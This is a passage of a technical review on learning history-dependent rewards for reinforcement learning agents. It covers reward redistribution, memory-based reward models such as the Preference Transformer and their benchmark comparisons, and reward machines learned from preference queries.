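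In both methods the predicted return is a sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's best solutions are exactly the rewards consistent with the ratings, if the model can represent the person's true reward. The model cannot do this in the key and treasure example. If a person rates the best trajectory "good", and rates five key steps and five treasure steps "bad", the same contradiction arises again. The ranking loss uses only predicted returns, so it could also train a network with memory.

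### Dividing a score among steps

A person can also score an episode in parts. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, give the example of a car journey that an evaluator scores from one checkpoint to the next. Each stretch is a bag with a single reward. A bag covering the whole trajectory gives the setting Early's team studied, and a bag of one step gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

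An agent can train on such rewards directly, but it learns slowly when feedback arrives long after the action that earned it. Reward redistribution divides each bag's reward among its steps. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for automated bidding on advertisements, gives each step a fraction of the bag's reward, and the fractions add up to one. Tang and colleagues prove that any division that keeps each bag's total the same leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, because every trajectory keeps the same total reward.

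This result means that a model can put points on the wrong steps and still lead to the right policy. But the proof uses undiscounted totals. Early's agents discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a point moved to an earlier step was worth more to them.

The agent also needs to know whatever the step rewards depend on. If a bag's reward depends on the order of events, dividing it among the steps has to take context into account. An agent that sees only the current state then has the same difficulty as Early's agents without the hidden state. *RUDDER* (2018), an early reward redistribution method, accounts for this in its proofs by adding a record of the reward accumulated so far to the state.

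Tang and colleagues use a transformer to divide each bag's reward among its steps, based on the steps before and after each one. They tested it on simulated robots with bags of irregular length, some of them overlapping or separated by gaps. With bags of 25 to 200 steps, a four-legged robot scored 5,123, against 2,272 with the best alternative. A one-legged hopping robot scored 3,500, against 3,353 with the best alternative, which treated all steps in a bag equally. How much a learned division helps depends heavily on the task. These scores came from a program that summed ordinary Markovian rewards, so the experiments test how well the method assigns credit, not whether it can discover a hidden rule. The method also needs the start and end of each bag as input.

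Much the same group dropped the plain sum in a related paper. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, predict the score of a stretch as

G = Σₜ wₜ rₜ

where the reward rₜ depends on the steps up to t and the weight wₜ depends on the whole stretch. The formula used by Early's team gives every step equal weight. The weighted version can represent an evaluator who judges a stretch mainly by its best moment, and it did better than earlier methods when a program produced scores of that kind. But wₜ can depend on events after step t, so no memory of the past is sure to determine it while the agent is still acting. For training, the model therefore computes each reward from a window of recent steps.

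Some newer methods lack this guarantee. *AttnSR* (2026) trains language-model agents on long tasks that end in a single reward for the outcome. It uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly later computation draws on earlier steps, to choose which steps get extra reward. This extra reward is positive if the outcome was above a running average and negative if it was below. The method adds it to the outcome reward instead of dividing that reward among the steps, so the total changes and the proof of the guarantee does not apply.

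Expert knowledge can sometimes replace a learned memory. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times*, study a health app that sends several activity suggestions a day and receives one reward at the end of the day, based on the user's commitment to being active. Experts draw a diagram of what influences what, and the method uses it, rather than a trained network, to determine which facts about the day to keep. Here the history affects what happens next as well as the reward.

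### Agents that learn their own memory

An agent can also learn a memory of its own, without the one in the reward model. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the rule that updates the memory and the rule that chooses actions together, both to maximise reward. Write mₜ for the agent's memory, oₜ for what it observes, ν for the update rule and φ for the action rule. The direction in which training moves both rules is the average over episodes of

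Σₜ Gₜ [∇ log ν(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + ∇ log φ(aₜ | mₜ)]

where Gₜ is the reward from step t to the end of the episode. The formula treats a change of memory like an action: if high rewards follow it, training makes it more likely.

Other methods train the memory to predict what the agent will observe next. This is the wrong target when the hidden state affects only the reward. In Early's task, holding the key does not change where the agent can go, so a memory trained only to predict positions could discard the key without losing accuracy. In five test environments, the method of Kar and colleagues did better than two methods that learned their memory through prediction. Kar and colleagues also prove that training converges, but only to a policy that small changes do not improve, which may not be the best one.

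Learning a memory from reward poses its own difficulty, because recording the key increases reward only if the policy already acts differently with and without it, and acting differently increases reward only if the memory already records the key. A memory taken from a trained reward model avoids this problem because it already records the key before the agent starts to learn.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows how serious the difficulty can be. In one of its tasks, an agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, so it needs to remember which steps were safe. When only success was rewarded, agents with one of five kinds of memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes, and an agent without memory in 6%. A bonus for visiting new places raised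 the best of the five to 63%, but the LSTM reached only 17% and the agent without memory fell to zero. Rewarding each step of progress along the path gave success rates of up to 75%, even without the bonus.

LSTMs did better in another study. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared several kinds of memory on five Atari games. LSTMs scored highest, and none of the others ran faster.

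The invisible path task also shows why the reward model's memory may not be enough for the agent. That memory needs to hold only what affects the reward, which in this task depends only on reaching the end. To get there, the agent has to remember the safe steps, so it would need its own memory even if its reward model were perfect.

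## Learning from human comparisons with a transformer

Unlike Early's team, Kim and colleagues trained a reward model with memory on real human comparisons. Their model, the Preference Transformer, uses the type of neural network behind modern language models. They tested it against a memoryless model on twelve standard robot datasets, and it performed much better. Other teams have since repeated the comparison with mixed results.

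### Weighted rewards with memory

The Preference Transformer gives a clip of H steps the score

G = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

As in Tang and colleagues' weighted sum, the reward r̂ₜ depends on the steps up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

If r̂ₜ ignores the past and every weight is 1, this reduces to the standard model. If only the weights are fixed at 1, it is an unweighted sum of history-dependent rewards, the form Early's team used. Both the weighted and unweighted sums of history-dependent rewards can satisfy the two key-and-treasure comparisons that no memoryless model could.

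The network computes the rewards and weights in two stages. Both use attention, an operation in which each step of a sequence draws information from other steps. The network gives each step a query, a key and a value. This key is unrelated to the one in the treasure task. The network multiplies the query of step i by the key of each step t, and a function called softmax turns the results into shares αᵢₜ that add up to one. The output for step i is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares.

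The first stage is a causal transformer, in which each step can draw only on itself and earlier steps. Its output for step t therefore summarises the clip up to t and contains nothing about the future. The second stage, the preference attention layer, computes a new query, key and value from each summary. The value is a single number, and this number is the reward r̂ₜ. Here attention runs in both directions, so each step can also draw on later ones. The layer averages its H outputs to get the score:

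G = (1/H) Σᵢ Σₜ αᵢₜ r̂ₜ = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ, where wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ αᵢₜ

A step's weight is thus the average share of attention it receives from all the steps in the clip. Suppose a clip has three steps with rewards 1, 2 and 5, and the last step receives 60% of the attention on average while the first two receive 20% each. The score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 3 = 3.6, while equal weights would give 2.67. Because the weights add up to one, the score is an average rather than a total, which changes only the scale when clips have equal length.

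### What reaches the agent

The agent trains on r̂ₜ alone. At each step, the reward model takes the last 100 steps as input and outputs the reward for the latest one. Training the agent does not use the weights, because they depend on steps the agent has not yet taken.

As a result, the agent may prefer behaviour that the model predicts people will reject. Suppose clip A has rewards 0, 0 and 3 with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and clip B has a reward of 2 at every step. A scores 2.4 and B scores 2, so the model gives A a 60% chance of being chosen. But the agent adds up the rewards without the weights, gets 3 for A and 6 for B, and learns to behave as in B. Kim's team mention using the weights in reinforcement learning as possible future work.

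The window also limits the memory to one hundred steps, the length of the clips that people compared (about three seconds of video). As with the four-frame Atari model, anything earlier is missing from the input.

### The first results on human labels

The twelve datasets cover three kinds of task. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker has to move forward as far as possible without wasting energy. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin.

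The agent trained offline, learning from recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. The researchers compared randomly chosen pairs of clips from the recordings, 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset. This took at most ten minutes of a person's time for most datasets and between one and two hours for the slowest. The trained reward model then assigned a reward to every recorded step, and an offline algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) learned a policy from the recordings and these rewards.

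The team compared three reward models trained on the same labels: a memoryless network, the LSTM with a skip connection from Early's experiments, and the Preference Transformer. They also trained agents on the benchmark's own task reward. The table shows averages over four datasets for each kind of task, with eight training runs per dataset. AntMaze and locomotion scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Robosuite scores are success rates in percent.

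| Average score | Task reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robosuite | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The transformer's lead is largest on AntMaze, where it scored higher than the memoryless model on all four datasets. On locomotion, most of the lead comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, which was recorded while a hopper was still learning. The transformer scored 84.54 on that dataset, and the memoryless model scored 11.56. On the other three locomotion datasets, the average lead is about four points.

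These scores measure success at the benchmark's task, which may differ from what people want. The researchers therefore also watched pairs of AntMaze agents without knowing which reward model had trained them, and they preferred the transformer's agents to those trained with either of the other models. In plots, the learned reward looked sensible, rising as the robot neared the goal and falling when the robot flipped over. The weights spiked at decisive moments, such as a turn towards the goal.

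The most direct evidence for memory comes from a separate demonstration in which the hopper learned to do a double backflip. Here the agent did act in its environment, exploring for 10,000 steps before the team gave 100 comparisons in each of three rounds. After these 300 comparisons, the hopper turned over twice in each jump. An agent trained with a memoryless reward model failed to learn this. Counting rotations requires a record of the past, and a single jump fits in the window. However, the team did not report success rates for this demonstration.

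### Does memory explain the gap?

The LSTM also has memory, but it scored only four points higher than the memoryless model on AntMaze, and all of that gain came from one dataset. On the other three datasets it averaged 11 points, compared with 17 for the memoryless model, and it also scored lower on Robosuite. Memory alone was therefore not enough to produce the transformer's results. The transformer differs from the LSTM in several other ways, including its weights and its size, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

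Kim's team also replaced the human labels with labels from a scripted teacher, which adds up the task reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. These labels don't depend on history, so memory should not help.

| Average score, scripted labels | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Locomotion | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Robosuite | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

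On AntMaze the transformer still leads the memoryless model by 24 points, compared with 29 on human labels. Most of the 29-point lead therefore cannot come from better modelling how people use history. Kim's team think the transformer uses the past to produce a better-shaped reward, one that guides the agent more effectively toward the goal. Both models may agree on which clips are good, while the transformer spreads the credit over the steps in a way that is easier to learn from. Early's team saw something similar in their Timer and Lunar Lander tasks, where a learned reward beat the true one.

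The AntMaze instructions support the same conclusion. The judges were told to prefer a robot that reaches the goal quickly, and to mark down one that wanders, falls over or walks away from the goal. A single state shows nearly all of this apart from wandering, because it contains the robot's position, posture and velocity.

On locomotion tasks, the transformer's lead shrinks from 21 points with human labels to half a point with scripted labels. We would expect this if people judge the robots' movements by their history and the script does not. Kim's team found that people and scripts often disagreed, in every kind of task. In one pair of clips, the script gave the higher rating to the ant closer to the goal, although that ant was lying on its back. In another, the script did not account for a walker falling down. The team concluded that tests with scripted teachers can mislead, since in some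 easy tasks memoryless models do better with scripted labels than with human ones.

But disagreement with the script does not show that people used history. A person who marks down an upside-down robot is reacting to something in the current state that the task reward leaves out. A later experiment on the same human labels suggests that a memoryless model can learn to do the same.

### A policy that cannot remember

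Hejna and Sadigh (2023) report that experiment in *Inverse Preference Learning* and also raise a more basic objection. Kim's team gave a memory to the reward model but not to the agent. IQL assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, so Hejna and Sadigh call the combination "theoretically inconsistent".

In the key-and-treasure task, for example, suppose the reward model is perfect and 60% of the treasure steps in the recordings come after a visit to the key zone. The model correctly labels those steps 1 and the rest 0. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds of treasure step, so it values both at their average, 0.6. Key steps are worth 0, so the agent goes straight to the treasure and earns nothing. Although the labels depended on history, the agent learned from their average at each state and action, which is a Markovian reward.

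The same argument applies to the transformer's scores on AntMaze. A policy without memory can benefit from a reward model's memory only through these averages. This supports the explanation based on better-shaped rewards. It also means the experiment could not test the main use of memory, which is to let the agent act differently after different histories.

Kim's team tried giving the agent some history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to its state. The transformer's average score fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on locomotion. They attribute this to IQL, whose settings had been tuned for Markovian problems. A single past reward is also a poor substitute for the hidden state. For example, after a step elsewhere in the maze, that reward would be 0 whether or not the agent had the key.

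Hejna and Sadigh removed the mismatch by removing the reward network, and the memory with it. Their method, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), uses the fact that many reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a function Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. This total consists of the immediate reward and the discounted value V of the next state s′, so the reward can be recovered by subtraction:

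r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states. If Q is 5, the next state is worth 4 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q until the rewards fit the human comparisons. It alternates these adjustments with updates from an ordinary offline algorithm, which keep V in line with the best available behaviour.

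IPL also adds a penalty on the squared implied rewards, because Q could otherwise grow without limit. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the comparison of two equally long clips unchanged, but it raises every Q by c / (1 − γ), or 100c when γ is 0.99. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 74 to 10. They prove that, with the penalty and for problems with finitely many states and actions, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward that best balances the comparisons against the penalty.

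They tested IPL on Kim's human labels for locomotion and Robosuite, and also trained their own memoryless reward model. The averages below come from their results for the individual datasets.

| Average score | Memoryless (Kim) | Transformer (Kim) | Memoryless (Hejna and Sadigh) | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 79.1 |
| Robosuite | 72.8 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 79.3 |

IPL did better than the transformer on five of the eight datasets and had the same overall average, 79.2, with about a tenth as many parameters. The new memoryless model also beat the transformer on five datasets, and its average was higher than both. Hejna and Sadigh credit careful tuning and a simple way of getting more out of the labels, which was to train on random sections of each clip, such as 64 of its 100 steps, and keep the whole clip's label. On hopper-medium-replay, their memoryless model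 scored 70, compared with 12 for Kim's.

So most of the transformer's lead on locomotion disappears when the memoryless model is better trained. The comparison is limited, though, because Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from Kim's paper without tuning it in the same way, and they left out AntMaze, where its lead was largest. IPL also doesn't solve tasks that need memory. Its implied reward depends only on the current state and action, with an average over possible next states, so it would fail on the key and the treasure like any other memoryless model.

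### Labels from a crowd

The comparisons so far used labels from a few specialists. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each dataset. Each AntMaze and locomotion clip lasted 200 steps. The workers saw written instructions and five worked examples, and the team discarded the labels of those who did badly on questions with known answers. In a check on one driving task, these measures raised agreement with an expert to 98%.

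The team trained a memoryless model and a version of the Preference Transformer on these labels, then used each model to train agents with the offline algorithms IQL, CQL and TD3BC. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, such as hammering a nail. Each cell shows the memoryless model first and the transformer second.

| Average score, crowd labels | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
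| Locomotion | 73.3 / 69.1 | 50.1 / 55.7 | 51.9 / 71.8 |
| AntMaze | 55.9 / 56.1 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 23.8 / 25.4 |
| Adroit | 49.3 / 54.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

The transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons, and the team judged it the more stable of the two. But with IQL, the strongest algorithm here and the one Kim's team used, the transformer no longer has an advantage on AntMaze. Both models match the task reward's score of 57.2 there. The larger number of labels may be one reason. Kim's team had suggested that memoryless models need more feedback because they are built on the wrong assumptions, and here they had two to twenty times as much.

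Many of the differences come from one or two datasets. Most of the transformer's lead on Adroit with IQL comes from one hammering dataset, where the memoryless model's score varied by 62 points between runs. The transformer's deficit on locomotion comes entirely from hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 23 and the memoryless model scored 87. The transformer's largest lead in Kim's results was on that same dataset.

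With the memoryless model and IQL, labels from the crowd and from scripted teachers led to similar scores on average, 73.3 and 73.7 on locomotion and 55.9 and 58.9 on AntMaze. Crowd labels did better on other tasks. Agents trained on them scored higher in all five Atari games, by a wide margin in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and by almost nothing in Pong. A simulated car completed a left turn across traffic in 70% of attempts with crowd labels and in 52% with scripted ones. *Uni-RLHF* suggests that scripts are short-sighted, while people judge a clip as a whole. However, the Atari agents used a memoryless reward model, so the advantage of crowd labels there did not depend on a reward with memory.

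### The same datasets, different winners

Several teams have now trained both memoryless models and transformers on the same recordings with IQL. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-ran Kim's comparison with 100 of the human labels per dataset and added a new transformer that processes states and actions as separate sequences before combining them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends this design and uses the *Uni-RLHF* crowd labels. The table compares memoryless models (first number) with transformers (second number) on two datasets.

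| Study | Labels | Hopper-medium-replay | AntMaze-large-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | researchers | 12 / 85 | 24 / 42 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Kim's | 30 / 69 | 8 / 18 |
| *Uni-RLHF* | crowd | 87 / 23 | 50 / 45 |
| *PrefMoE* | crowd | 28 / 79 | 6 / 37 |

(The transformer in the last row is the one from *PrefMMT*. In the second row it is the Preference Transformer.)

The last two rows use the same crowd labels, but the memoryless model scored 50 on AntMaze in one study and 6 in the other. Something other than memory must explain this difference, which is larger than any gap between memoryless models and transformers in that column.

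The constant that comparisons cannot determine may be part of the reason. In the hopper and walker tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so mostly positive rewards favor staying upright and mostly negative rewards favor falling early. Adding a constant to every reward can switch between these cases without changing any comparison of equal-length clips. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an output function that rules out negative rewards for these two robots, but leaves the rewards unchanged in tasks that do not end early.

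Offline learning can also magnify small errors, because the algorithm can join pieces of different recorded trajectories into a new one. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model overestimates the reward for one step as 3 instead of 2. The agent then prefers a joined-up trajectory containing this step to a recorded one that is better. An agent's score therefore depends on where the reward model's errors fall as well as on how well the model predicts people's choices. On the four datasets where another model's agent outscored theirs, Zhao and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions still correlated better with human judgements of 50 new pairs of clips.

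The results on these benchmarks do not show that memory helps in general. Kim's result on AntMaze held up in one repetition. Using a smaller set of labels, Zhao's team measured averages of 41 for the Preference Transformer, 17 for the memoryless model and 9 for the LSTM. But with new human labels for four robot-arm tasks, all three models had success rates of 62% to 63%. The transformer from *PrefMMT* reached 73% on the same tasks. Its success rate fell to 62% when the team removed either the part that processes states and actions separately or the part that combines them, although both reduced versions could still use past steps.

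*PrefMoE* reports the best averages of the newer models, but part of its lead depends on a weak baseline. On its two AntMaze datasets, it averaged 55, while its own memoryless baseline averaged 26. The memoryless model in *Uni-RLHF* averaged 61 on the same datasets and labels. On the six locomotion datasets in both studies, *PrefMoE* averaged 84 and the memoryless model in *Uni-RLHF* averaged 81.

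*PrefMoE* mainly addresses disagreement between judges rather than memory. It trains four versions of the final reward layers and mixes their outputs in proportions that depend on the clip, so different versions can specialise in different standards of judgement. Its lead over the single-version model was negligible with labels from ten workers and grew as the number of workers rose to 100.

The same study also found that the more flexible models were more sensitive to wrong labels. When Yuan and colleagues reversed some of the crowd's labels at random, the *PrefMMT* transformer lost about 7 points for every additional 10% of labels reversed, while a memoryless model that filters out suspicious labels lost 2.5. With 30% reversed, the memoryless model scored 59.8 and *PrefMMT* scored 57.0. *PrefMoE* lost about 3.4 points per 10% and stayed ahead of both.

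Memoryless reward models remain in use for human comparisons, for example in *PrefO2O* (2026), a method published in October.

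## Learning a finite-state reward from comparisons

A reward machine keeps track of the past with a short list of situations and rules for moving between them. People can read this memory, unlike that of an LSTM or a transformer, which stores the past as numbers with no assigned meaning. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that an algorithm can learn a reward machine exactly, mostly from comparisons, provided the teacher never makes a mistake.

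### States, events and rewards

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, a set of events Z, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. When event z occurs in state u, the machine outputs the reward δᵣ(u, z) and moves to state δᵤ(u, z). A separate labelling function turns what happens in the environment into events, such as "entered the key zone".

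The key-and-treasure rule needs two machine states. Each cell below gives the next state and the reward.

| Machine state | Key zone | Treasure zone | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key (start) | has key, 0 | no key, 0 | no key, 0 |
| Has key | has key, 0 | has key, 1 | has key, 0 |

The machine state is the hidden state h, and δᵤ is its update rule. The first row rules out the drift that caused errors in Early's Key model, because only the key zone leads to "has key". The machine's owner can also edit it directly. If the treasure should count only once, the owner adds a third state, "done", in which every event gives 0, and redirects the rewarded transition to it. A neural network would need new training data to learn the same change.

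Programs can check a machine too. Rens and Raskin give the example of a battery factory where one assembly process could later cause an explosion. If every sequence that includes this process earns less than some threshold, any sequence that earns more is safe.

The drawback is that the memory must be finite. Early's Charger task would need 51 states, one for each level of charge from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, and a continuous quantity would have to be rounded.

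### How L* finds the states

Hsiung's team built on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* assumes a teacher who knows the correct machine and answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner presents a sequence of events and asks for the output. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposed machine gives the wrong output.

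L* relies on the fact that two histories need separate states only if some continuation gives them different outputs. It keeps a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns. Each cell holds the output after that history and that continuation, and histories with identical rows share a state. Before L* proposes a machine, the table must pass two tests:

- It is closed if adding one event to a listed history always produces a row that some listed history already has. If not, L* lists the new history.
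- It is consistent if histories with identical rows still have identical rows after the same extra event. If not, L* adds a column that separates them.

### From values to comparisons

People find it easier to compare sequences than to give exact scores, so Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm, REMAP, replaces the membership query with a preference query. The person says which of two sequences ends with the higher reward, or that they tie.

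Unlike the comparisons in earlier sections, this one counts only the reward at the last step. "Key, treasure, elsewhere" therefore ties with "elsewhere, elsewhere, elsewhere", although their returns are 1 and 0. To compare returns, the machine would have to output a running total, with a state for each possible total. REMAP attaches outputs to states instead of transitions, so it needs three states for the key and the treasure. With running totals, it would need six for five-step episodes and infinitely many for episodes of unlimited length.

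REMAP works in a loop:

1. It puts a variable, standing for an unknown reward, in every empty cell of the table.
2. It sorts the sequences by means of preference queries. Each answer becomes a constraint, such as x < y or x = y.
3. It merges variables that the answers declare equal, a step known as unification. The table then has no more distinct variables than there are possible rewards.
4. It checks whether the table is closed and consistent. If not, it extends the table and returns to step 1.
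5. A constraint solver chooses a reward for each variable from a known list, in keeping with all the constraints. The result is a concrete machine.
6. It submits this machine as an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample and its true reward. REMAP adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the table, records the reward and continues.

The solver may have to guess which rewards to assign. For example, if the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5 and the table contains two variables, x and y, with x < y, three assignments fit. Counterexamples come with true rewards, which correct wrong guesses.

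### An example with two events

Hsiung's team illustrate REMAP with two events, a and b. We can think of b as reaching a goal and a as anything else. The reward is 1 the first time b occurs and 0 at every other step.

REMAP starts with the empty history and its two extensions, a and b. The teacher says that a ties with the empty history and that b is better. The empty history and a therefore share a variable x, and b gets y, with x < y. No listed history has the row y, so the table is not closed. REMAP adds b to the listed histories and queries the teacher about its extensions, ba and bb, which both tie with the empty history.

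The table is now closed and consistent, with two states. Since the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, the solver sets x = 0 and y = 1. The resulting machine rewards every b except one that comes directly after a rewarded b. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample bab, whose last step earns 0 but is predicted to earn 1.

REMAP adds ba and bab to the listed histories. The empty history and ba both have the row x, but adding b to them gives y in one case and x in the other. REMAP therefore adds b as a column:

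| History | Reward now | Reward after one more b |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | x | y |
| b | y | x |
| ba | x | x |
| bab | x | x |

There are three different rows, so the new machine has three states: goal not yet reached, goal just reached and goal reached earlier. The teacher accepts it. By then the table covers 14 different sequences, and REMAP has sent two equivalence queries.

### What REMAP guarantees

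With a perfect teacher, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states and there are r possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, because every counterexample reveals a missing state or determines the value of a reward. In the example, the limit is four. The number of preference queries grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

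That bound on the size of the table treats the number of events as fixed. In practice, an event is often a combination of yes-or-no facts, such as "has coffee" and "is in the office". Each additional fact doubles the number of possible events, so ten facts give 1,024, and the bound grows in proportion.

An exact equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences. A program that holds the correct machine can answer it, but most teachers could only test a sample. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP then finds a machine with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − d, if the teacher tests

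(1/ε) × [ln(1/d) + j ln 2]

random sequences for the j-th equivalence query. For an error rate of 1% and a probability of 95%, that means 369 sequences for the first query and 577 for the fourth. Even the three-state machine above could require 1,893 tests.

The team tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid worlds. In the four OfficeWorld tasks, an agent patrols rooms or fetches items such as coffee and mail. In the ten CraftWorld tasks, it collects materials and makes tools in a set order while avoiding hazards. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct machine every time. With sampled queries, the team ran it 100 times per task. As the teacher tested more sequences, the share of correct machines approached 100%, and the reward gap between agents trained on the learned machines and agents trained on the true ones shrank. The team judged correctness on about 36,000 test sequences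 for the simpler tasks and up to 24.6 million for the hardest.

Learning from comparisons did not take many more queries than learning from reward values. The exact version needed about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons for a table of N sequences. For 1,000 sequences, that would be about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would need 1,000 exact rewards.

The sampled guarantee covers only sequences like those the teacher tests. The test sequences averaged five events, and only about 1.2% had more than twenty. A rule that matters only after the twentieth event could therefore go unnoticed until an agent with longer episodes encountered it.

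### Could a person be the teacher?

The teacher in these experiments was a program that computed every answer from the correct machine, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. A single wrong answer can cause serious errors. If the teacher in the two-event example had said that b ties with the empty history, REMAP would have merged x and y and lost the difference between rewarded and unrewarded steps. A later answer that b is better than a would then contradict the earlier ones, and the solver would find no solution.

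A person who is right 99% of the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 1,460 comparisons right. Majority votes would help if people's mistakes were independent. With fifteen judges per comparison, each right 90% of the time, there would be about a 95% chance that every majority answer was correct. That would take almost 22,000 judgements, and voting would not remove mistakes that most of the judges share.

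The method also needs the true rewards of counterexamples, because preference queries reveal the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Suppose a task has three possible rewards. Every preference query would have the same answer whether they were 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. But an agent choosing between one top reward and two middle ones should take the top reward in the first case and the two middle ones in the second. Hsiung's team mention weaker feedback, such as "the reward is not 1", but their proofs assume that the teacher gives the exact value.

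REMAP also needs a vocabulary of the right events in advance. If the vocabulary omits "entered the key zone", for example, two histories that should receive different rewards can be recorded as the same sequence of events, and no machine over those events can be correct. Some queries may make little sense to a person because they describe impossible sequences, such as being in two rooms at once.

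These problems look manageable for a small machine. A person can read three states and their transitions, may spot an error without testing hundreds of sequences, and could set the few distinct rewards by hand. Neither reading the machine for errors nor setting its rewards by hand is realistic with dozens of states and a thousand possible events.

### Learning from rewards the agent receives

If the environment gives history-dependent rewards, it can take the teacher's place. Rens and Raskin's agent answers a membership query by acting until it has experienced the requested sequence and then reporting the rewards. It treats any reward that its current machine failed to predict as a counterexample.

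They tested this in a world where an agent finds a treasure map, gets equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it. The agent's attempts to move failed 5%, 15% or 25% of the time. It learned the correct machine in every trial, taking about eight minutes and 240 to 340 attempts at membership queries on average. An agent that planned with the machine earned average returns of 495 to 1,459 over 2,000 steps, while one that acted at random earned about −1,800.

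Random movement makes it hard to reproduce a requested sequence. In a follow-up, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, the agent computes the policy most likely to produce the sequence, which requires knowing how the environment behaves. The agent restarts whenever it goes off course. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.89. An expert also states an average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the best policy for the current machine falls short of it, the machine must be wrong, and the agent explores at random until it finds a counterexample.

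Gaon and Brafman did not assume that the agent knows the environment, and L* gave them mixed results. They compared it with EDSM, which builds a tree with a branch for every recorded history, then merges states as long as no merged state contains both rewarded and unrewarded histories. L* did much better in a task with no movement, where only the order of the actions mattered. But it made little progress in 25 million steps of a harder grid-world task, where a robot moved as intended only 60% of the time and earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. EDSM, combined with a learning algorithm called R-max, came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps. L* sometimes worked from wrong reward labels, because the program recorded a sequence as unrewarded if the robot could not reproduce it within a set number of attempts. L* again did better than EDSM when the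 reward depended only on the robot's last two moves.

### Noisy rewards and unreliable sensors

These methods assume that the same sequence always earns the same reward. With noisy rewards, they find no machine that fits, or a huge one that reproduces the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025, the longer version of a 2022 conference paper) lets each transition output a probability distribution over rewards. In its example, a miner sells gold for about 1 and platinum for about 1.1, and the prices fluctuate. An observed reward contradicts the machine only if it differs from the expected reward by more than a known limit. Human scores are noisy too, but a careless click can be wrong by any amount, so no such limit is available.

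*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) also deals with mistakes, in this case from sensors that sometimes report events that did not happen or miss ones that did. The agent keeps a probability for each machine state, such as 80% for "has coffee". A logic-based learning program looks for a machine that has short rules and contradicts few of the recorded episodes. In OfficeWorld, agents with learned machines usually did as well as agents with handwritten ones, except in some of the noisiest settings. When every relevant sensor was noisy, the method worked reliably as long as a reported event was real at least 75% of the time. At 50%, training did not finish within 24 hours.

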